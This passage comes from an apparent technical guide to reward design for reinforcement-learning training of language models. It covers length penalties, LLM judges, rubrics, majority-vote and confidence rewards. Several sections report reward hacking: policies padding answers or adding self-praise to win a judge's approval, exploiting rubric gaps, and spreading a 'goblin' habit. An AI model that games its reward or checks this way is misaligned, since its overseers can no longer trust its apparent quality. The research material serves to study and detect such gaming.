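| None | 86.9%, 1,700 tokens | 31.1%, 8,301 tokens |
| Plain length penalty | 77.2%, 224 tokens | 27.5%, 6,437 tokens |
| DDCA | 86.9%, 672 tokens | 29.8%, 6,109 tokens |

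DDCA removed 60% of the tokens on the easy problems without losing accuracy. It removed about a quarter of the tokens on the hard problems, where accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The plain penalty did worse on both benchmarks.

These results don't quite match Peng and colleagues' explanation that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems and too weak on easy ones. In the table, the plain penalty shortened the easy solutions by 87% and did the most damage there. The reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and the division scales that difference up to the same size however small γ is. DDCA doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the comparison changes several things at once and can't show which of them preserved accuracy.

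### How GRPO's loss favours some lengths

Completions can get longer or shorter even if no reward depends on their length. The original version of GRPO divides each completion's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. Every token in a completion has the same advantage, but a token in a long completion has less influence on the update than one in a short completion.

In an example group of two correct and two wrong answers, one answer of each kind has 200 tokens and the other has 800. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows the weight on each token when the program divides by the answer's own length and then by four, the size of the group. The last column shows the weight when the program instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, here 2,000, as in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*.

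| Completion | Own length | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.00125 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | +0.00031 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00125 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00031 | −0.0005 |

With the original formula, training reinforces each token of the short correct answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one, and discourages the tokens of wrong answers in the same ratio. Correct answers therefore tend to become shorter and wrong ones longer. If a model fails most of the time, its completions may grow only because long failures get a weaker penalty per token. A designer could mistake this growth for the model learning to reason at greater length.

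Dividing by the total removes the difference within a group. Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the standard deviation, solves the problem by dividing by a constant.

Length can also change for reasons unrelated to the loss. Xin and colleagues compared three rewards: correctness, format alone, and format with length. Completions became shorter during the first 30 steps under all three, which the team attributes to the model dropping redundant text as it learned the format. After that, only the run with the length reward showed sustained growth in length. Measuring the effect of a length reward therefore requires a comparison run without it.

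### Reasoning that shrinks when only the label counts

Rewarding only the final answer can also make a model's reasoning much shorter. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts violate the company's policies. The models were supposed to go through the policy step by step and then give a verdict of true or false. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched a stored label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some completions contained almost nothing except the verdict.

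When a model has only two possible verdicts to choose from, it can often be right without explaining why. As in the nine-token collapse, training preserves the reasoning only if it improves the verdict.

Shortening the text also distorted a measure of its quality. The team used another language model to look for factual errors in the reasoning, and the error rate fell during training. Liu and colleagues attribute most of this fall to the shorter text, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. For example, if each statement has a 10% chance of being false, a text with ten independent statements has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, while a text with two has a 19% chance. Counting errors per statement would avoid this distortion.

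The team then added rewards for format, for reasoning within a target range of lengths, and for reasoning that a judge or a person approved of. The table shows the effect on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many violations the model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

| Rewards | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
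| Label, format, length and quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The length reward did not improve the first model's score. The second model's score rose by 0.07, but the uncertainty ranges, 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.44 to 0.63, overlap widely. Both models scored highest with a further reward based on the content of their reasoning.

Kmainasi and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in meme classification. Without a minimum length, the model wrote very short or empty reasoning blocks and still earned most of the reward. They tripled the weight on the minimum in a later training stage that used no human labels, where they thought such shrinkage was more likely. The minimum guarantees only that the block contains text, so a designer would still have to read samples to see whether the text is useful.

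DDCA shortened reasoning on grade-school problems by 60% without changing accuracy, so much of the omitted text was probably unnecessary for finding the answer. Some of it may still have helped a reader check the solution, which accuracy doesn't measure. This matters in content moderation, where a person may need to review the reasons for a decision.

### Higher scores from longer text

A length reward can also serve as a check on another reward. In *How2Everything*, the model receives a goal, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. A judge compares the steps with a reference procedure and passes them if it finds no failure that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. Chang and colleagues trained models on this verdict, together with a check for correctly numbered steps and the band-shaped length reward described above.

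Two of the models were also trained without the length reward. The table gives the share of test procedures that passed and the average length relative to the reference.

| Model | Before training | With length reward | Without length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5%, length 1.01 | 54.4%, length 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6%, length 1.00 | 67.0%, length 1.53 |

Removing the length reward raised the judge's scores by 11 and 18 points, and the procedures were 34% and 53% longer than the references. Chang and colleagues interpret the extra gain as gaming of the judge, since judges often prefer longer texts. They call the runs without the length reward preliminary, so other settings may have differed too.

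Another analysis in the same work can be used to estimate how much of the gap could be due to length. Across seven models without this training, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference went with 1.5% higher odds of passing, after adjusting for topic, number of steps and resources. At that rate, the greater length would raise the 4-billion-weight model's pass rate from 43.5% to about 56%, compared with an actual 54.4%. The 8-billion-weight model's predicted rate is about 68%, compared with an actual 67.0%. By this rough calculation, the usual relationship between length and the judge's verdict is strong enough to account for the entire difference.

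That relationship may not be entirely bias. These procedures often left out a time, quantity or temperature, and adding that detail makes a step longer and more useful. The length reward could therefore have suppressed some real improvements along with the padding. Chang and colleagues confirmed with two other judges that the models trained with the length reward had improved, but did not report the same check for the longer procedures. Human ratings of those procedures could show how much of the extra gain was real.

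## Rewards for quality, given by a judge without a reference

The judge in *How2Everything* compared each set of steps with a reference procedure. Without a reference, a judge has only the prompt, the completion and what it learned in training. A designer can still get a number from it by having it score the completion, choose the better of two completions, answer a yes-or-no question, or check the completion against a list of criteria.

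### Scores and comparisons

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested, among other rewards, a judge's rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Such a rating can only reflect the text the judge is given. A sample judge in Prime Intellect's older documentation rates writing quality from 0 to 10 but is given the response without the question, so a well-written answer to a different question would score just as high.

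Whole-number ratings often tie, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the probabilities that the judge assigns to the scores from 0 to 9:

reward = sum of (score × probability of that score)

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.8 and a 6 with probability 0.2. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the rewards are 7.4 and 6.8.

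A pairwise judge reads two completions and picks the better one. The reward can then be the share of comparisons that a completion wins within its group. If four completions have a clear order, they earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however much they differ in quality. The group's average is always 0.5, so the average reward can't show whether the model is improving. Comparing every pair in a group of eight also takes 28 judgments, while rating each completion takes only eight. Liu and colleagues mainly used ratings for this reason.

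### Asking whether the answer is correct

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked the judge a general question about each completion, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes". Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6, so the reward mostly discourages answers that the judge considers almost certainly wrong.

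They trained a 4-billion-weight model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with the model acting as its own judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained on the stored answers. When they trained it far beyond this point, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problems.

Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

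Giving the judge a few true answers helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts supplied them for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The reward is then no longer fully reference-free.

Asking the judge about reasoning can also teach a model something that stored answers can't. In another experiment, the model saw the true answer in its prompt during training and a random answer during testing. Models rewarded for correctness, whether checked against stored answers or by the judge's "Yes", learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded when the judge found that its solution led logically from the question to an answer was right more than 80% of the time in testing.

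### A weighted rubric

A rubric divides quality into criteria that a judge checks separately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that includes negative weights for undesirable properties and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

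reward = (weight of desirable properties present + weight of undesirable properties absent) / total weight

The formula ignores the minus signs when adding up the weights. Here is a possible rubric for the supplier's email:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives Friday as the new delivery day | 5 |
| Asks for the new warehouse address and gives the deadline, noon on Wednesday | 4 |
| Mentions the original delivery day, Tuesday | 1 |
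| Contains a claim that isn't in the email | −2 |

The weights add up to 12. A short, accurate summary that doesn't mention Tuesday gets 5 for the delivery day, 4 for the request and 2 for making no false claim, so its reward is 11/12, or 0.92. A summary that mentions Tuesday but omits the deadline gets 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, so its reward is 8/12, or 0.67.

Suppose a careless judge gives full credit for the request even when the deadline is missing. The table shows the rewards from a careful and a careless judge, with GRPO's advantages in brackets.

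| Summary | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate, without Tuesday | 0.92 (+0.73) | 0.92 (+0.34) |
| Omits the deadline | 0.67 (−0.37) | 1.00 (+0.69) |
| Gives Thursday, otherwise complete | 0.42 (−1.46) | 0.42 (−1.71) |
| Complete, but repeats itself for 300 words | 1.00 (+1.10) | 1.00 (+0.69) |

The careless judge ranks the summary without a deadline above the short, accurate one, which is a judge error that a better judge would correct. The repetitive summary gets the highest reward even from the careful judge because no criterion covers length or repetition. This is a rubric error, so a better judge applying the same rubric would still make it.

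Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the scores for each criterion with fixed weights, which they found could be brittle. However, the weighted sum lets a designer see which criterion produced a surprising reward.

### Rubrics written without a reference answer

A language model could write the email rubric from the email alone, so a reward based on it would be reference-free. Many published rubrics, however, draw on a reference answer. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. The rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, which the model that wrote the rubric took from a stored answer. The judge isn't given that answer, but it gets the figure from the rubric.

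The team compared such rubrics with ones written without a reference answer. It trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote the rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
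| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing the rubrics without reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points, but it was still 8.1 points higher than with a direct rating. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics recovered part of the loss. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, with GPT-4o the best.

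The team used GPT-4o-mini both to give the rewards and to grade the trained models on HealthBench. Some of the gains may therefore come from the models adapting to that judge rather than giving better medical answers.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's progress was real by comparing the training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same completions but was not used in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. Each subject had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On completions from the model before this training, the weak judge's verdicts differed from the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria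 and 24% of science criteria, while the strong judge's differed on 8% in each subject.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

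By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the apparent progress was wrong by the panel's standard. The true share may be higher, since credit counted as right if even one panel judge agreed with it. However, an inconsistent judge can change its verdict on a criterion without any change in quality, and such reversals also count as new credit. They could explain part of the initial 39%, but are less likely to explain the rise. Models with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same pattern with the weak medical judge.

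On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak medical judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The team used another model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the completion met only part of a multi-part criterion, as in the summary without a deadline. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the completion only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones would give judges fewer chances to make the most common kind of mistake.

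Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judges, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

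### When the rubric leaves something out

Even with the strong judge, training produced answers that the panel usually preferred only when it used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

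The panel also rated both models' answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The composition of the rubrics suggests a reason. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something was absent. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Answers also became much longer and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that an answer should mention, but they cannot list every false or irrelevant statement that it might add.

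This evidence is correlational, because the team didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on errors. The team also did only one run per setting, and models judged the comparisons that didn't use a rubric. But a preference for long answers can't explain the result, since the panel preferred the untrained model's answers, which were shorter.

The disagreement also shows that HealthBench is a limited check. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on it, but presence criteria make up 76.1% of the benchmark's weight, so it has the same omission as the training rubrics and can miss the damage.

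*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on 169 tasks that have no valid solution, so the only honest response is to state that none exists. On a selected set of 45 difficult tasks, answers written to exploit the rubric succeeded 36% of the time against rubrics from the best rubric writer, but never against rubrics that followed a prepared statement of which claims were allowed. The exact rates are uncertain, because changing only how the study checked for success, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

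### How quickly a model finds a bias

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to use. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A separate judge set the bonus to 1 if the completion had a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the completion itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO in eight runs, testing each feature on general instructions and on medical questions.

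Six of the runs ended in reward gaming, which the team dated to between steps 68 and 478. The model never exploited blessings in general instructions or the special layout in medical answers. Both features were rare in those settings, so the model may not have produced enough examples to learn from.

| Task and feature | Start of gaming | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 |
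| Medical, certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical, self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions, self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful completions during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful completions. Within each task, gaming began earlier for features with a higher ratio. This fits the covariance rule, since the ordinary score already reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers.

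Once gaming began, the feature usually spread quickly. The layout was an exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring completions, whatever the size of the bonus. The model was also worst at producing the layout on request, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

The biases also reduced how much the models learned. Training without a bonus gave 33.3% on the instruction benchmark IFBench and 47.4% on HealthBench. The runs with gaming scored 23.7% to 27.3% on IFBench and 36.1% to 44.4% on HealthBench. Self-praise lowered both scores the most, even though the model took longest to learn it.

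Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searched the training logs for when gaming began, without seeing the planted bonus. Its best version found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read the logs one step at a time missed three of the six, because a blessing or a compliment looks harmless until it becomes widespread.

### A style reward in production

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar problem in OpenAI's released models. After the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company didn't consider this alarming at the time.

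The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

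OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words. GRPO would reinforce such a difference, because it compares completions of the same prompt. OpenAI doesn't specify which algorithm it used or whether a judge gave the score, but the reward measured a style and unintentionally favored certain words.

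The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Reusing the model's own outputs could spread the habit further, because some rewarded responses mentioned creatures, and the model learned to use the words even more readily when it was later trained to imitate such responses. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

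In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also filtered creature words out of the training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

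A single mention of a goblin is harmless, so a judge that reads one response at a time would have little reason to penalize it. The problem was visible only in how often goblins appeared across many responses, which a designer can measure by comparing word counts before and after training.

### Stronger judges and judges that reason

Replacing the weak judge with a strong one greatly reduced wrong credit in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. It also helped overall quality, as rated without the rubric. In science, that rating fell by 0.31 points after training instead of 1.65. But a judge that is strong at the start may not stay strong enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also report that some policies trained against a judge collapsed onto near-empty outputs that the judge approved.

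Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning before giving a score helps the judge. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. After this training, the two kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's scores almost equally well on a fixed set of answers.

Policies trained with the immediate judges got rising scores from those judges but eventually falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B. This happened even with a judge of 14 billion weights, and giving the immediate judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't solve the problem. By contrast, training with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion weights led to high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

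Much of this success was misleading, however, because the policies had learned to write texts that judges scored highly but that did not do what the user had asked. One policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. A high score from a second, stronger judge therefore does not prove quality, so someone still has to read the outputs.

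Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many computers to run the judge as to train the policy, and a full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### Rubric Dropout

A less compute-intensive approach changes which criteria count at each step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly leave out some of the rubric's criteria and calculate the reward from the rest. They score all completions of a prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable.

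In the email rubric, leaving out the criterion about Tuesday reduces the total weight from 12 to 11. The short summary then earns 11/11, the same as the repetitive one, so mentioning Tuesday brings no advantage at that step. A habit that satisfies only one criterion is therefore rewarded less consistently, but a summary that is better in many ways usually still scores higher.

The team trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, it tested them on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for models with 8 billion weights.

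| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the medical peak and raised the science peak by about two points. Its main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to step 600, but finding that peak requires a judge more reliable than the one used in training. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, as was giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between completions.

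Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, such as "well organised" and "clearly structured". If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The team therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which improved the results further.

Dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. The stronger judge in these tests also followed rubrics, so the gains mainly show that the models made less use of the training judge's mistakes. They don't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the answers.

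### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing criteria in advance. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer is Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Their method, RubricArmor, automates this process. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another model confirms the defect. A third model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

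The team tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Accuracy in picking the better response was 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the prompt and 77.1% with repaired rubrics. It was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing an actual defective response. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark, so most of the improvement came from better wording.

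The team then trained three models with the rubrics and compared the results with those of four other ways of generating rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed competitor, the 3-billion-weight model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%. Training with the unrepaired rubrics raised it to only 18.2%. For a newer 4-billion-weight model, the difference was much smaller, 42.4% against 41.7%.

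The judge in these comparisons was GPT-4.1, which also preferred the misleading texts in the experiment with reasoning judges. RubricArmor also relies on a language model to confirm each defect. If that model wrongly objects to a good response, the repaired rubric will penalise good responses during training.

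## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

Without a stored answer or a reliable judge, a designer can still look for signs of correctness in the model's completions. If a model attempts a mathematics problem 64 times, the answer it reaches most often is more likely to be right than one it reaches once. Answers may also be right more often when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens it writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls rewards based on these signs intrinsic because they come only from the model being trained.

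### Majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. The policy writes 64 completions for each question, and a program extracts the final answers. The most common answer becomes the label, even if it has far less than half the votes. The reward for completion i is

R_i = 1 if answer i matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

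In code, with `None` for a completion that has no readable answer:

```python
from collections import Counter

def vote_rewards(answers):
    votes = Counter(a for a in answers if a is not None)
    if not votes:
        return [0.0] * len(answers)
    label, _ = votes.most_common(1)[0]
    return [float(a == label) for a in answers]
```

Without the filter in the first line of the function, "no answer" could win the vote.

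A format or length score depends on a single completion, whatever the value of its answer. The vote compares that value with the answers in the rest of the group. In the email task, if a program could extract the delivery day from each summary and most summaries gave Friday, the vote would score the Friday summaries above the Thursday ones that tied with them on format and length. The vote can't score whole summaries this way, because two good summaries rarely match word for word.

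*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compared the voting reward with a format reward on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote its own practice questions. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8% with the voting reward, but only to 82.6% with the format reward. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 60.0% with the voting reward and to 55.3% with the format reward, so format alone produced most of the gain there.

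In Zuo and colleagues' best-known result, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0%.

### A wrong label with mostly right rewards

These gains are surprising, because on hard questions the most common answer is often wrong. For example, 4 of the 64 completions might share a wrong answer, while 2 give the right answer and the other 58 each give a different wrong answer.

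| Completions | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with the leading wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| 2 with the right answer | 0 | 1 |
| 58 with other wrong answers | 0 | 0 |

Although the label is wrong, 58 of the 64 rewards (91%) are right, because a wrong answer correctly earns 0 as long as it differs from the wrong label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME questions, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's answers were widely scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of the total.

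The 92% figure overstates how useful the reward is. In the example, GRPO over all 64 completions gives an advantage of +3.87 to the four completions that share the most common wrong answer, and −0.26 to everything else, including the two right answers. A function that always returned 0 would be right for 62 of the 64 completions but provide no training signal. The checker score J is also slightly negative, at 1 − 4/62 − 2/2 = −0.06. The useful signal must therefore come mainly from the 37% of questions with a right label, where every reward is right. On the other questions, lucky hits mostly limit the harm done by the wrong label.

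Lucky hits also require many possible wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 64 votes might split into 24 for a wrong option, 16 for the right one and 24 for the other two. Only the last 24 answers, or 38%, would get the correct reward. This may be one reason Zuo and colleagues found small changes on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Across six models, GPQA scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points, while scores on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 7 to 40 points.

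### Entropy and self-certainty

Other intrinsic rewards measure confidence and don't need to extract an answer. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability p_j to every token j in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −sum of p_j log p_j

The entropy H of the model's next-token distribution is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The reward is the average of −H over the tokens in the completion, so confident completions score higher.

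Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution. For a vocabulary of V tokens, its value at one position is

−(1/V) × sum of log(V p_j)

The reward is again the average over the completion. The two measures can disagree, as this example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
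| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

The second row is more confident than the third when measured by entropy. Self-certainty reverses the order because two tokens in the third row have almost no probability, even though the other two are about equally likely.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with models trained on other rewards.

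| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Stored answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward came close to training with stored answers in mathematics and did better on the programming test, LiveCodeBench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty rewards the whole reasoning process, while the other two rewards depend only on the final answer.

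### Why agreement can reward a shared mistake

A majority vote cancels out errors that differ between completions, but completions from the same model may share a misconception. In that case, taking more samples only identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, whether or not it is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that one kind of error in these labels can't generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision.

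Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. Tilting the policy towards the vote reward by increasing amounts t gives these probabilities:

| t | Leading wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% |

He et al. prove that repeated updates bring the probability of the leading answer to 1 if it stays in the lead and every update makes enough progress. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards. In a test on four single problems with 1,024 samples each, the leading answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

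Sharpening can raise average accuracy considerably. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time, more often than any other answer, and the right answer to a second question 20% of the time, less often than some wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 30%. After full sharpening, the model always gives the answer it used to give most often, so its accuracy is 100% on the first question and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

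When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward, its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident. Training on one problem can still help with another. When they trained on six problems where the highest-scoring completion was mostly wrong, the model began to solve two problems it had not trained on. Such transfer could explain how one of Zuo and colleagues' models ended up more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote.

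### How the rewards collapse

He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority voting matched or exceeded training on stored answers early on, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

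The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole completion made answers very short, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is highly predictable and so lowers the average entropy.

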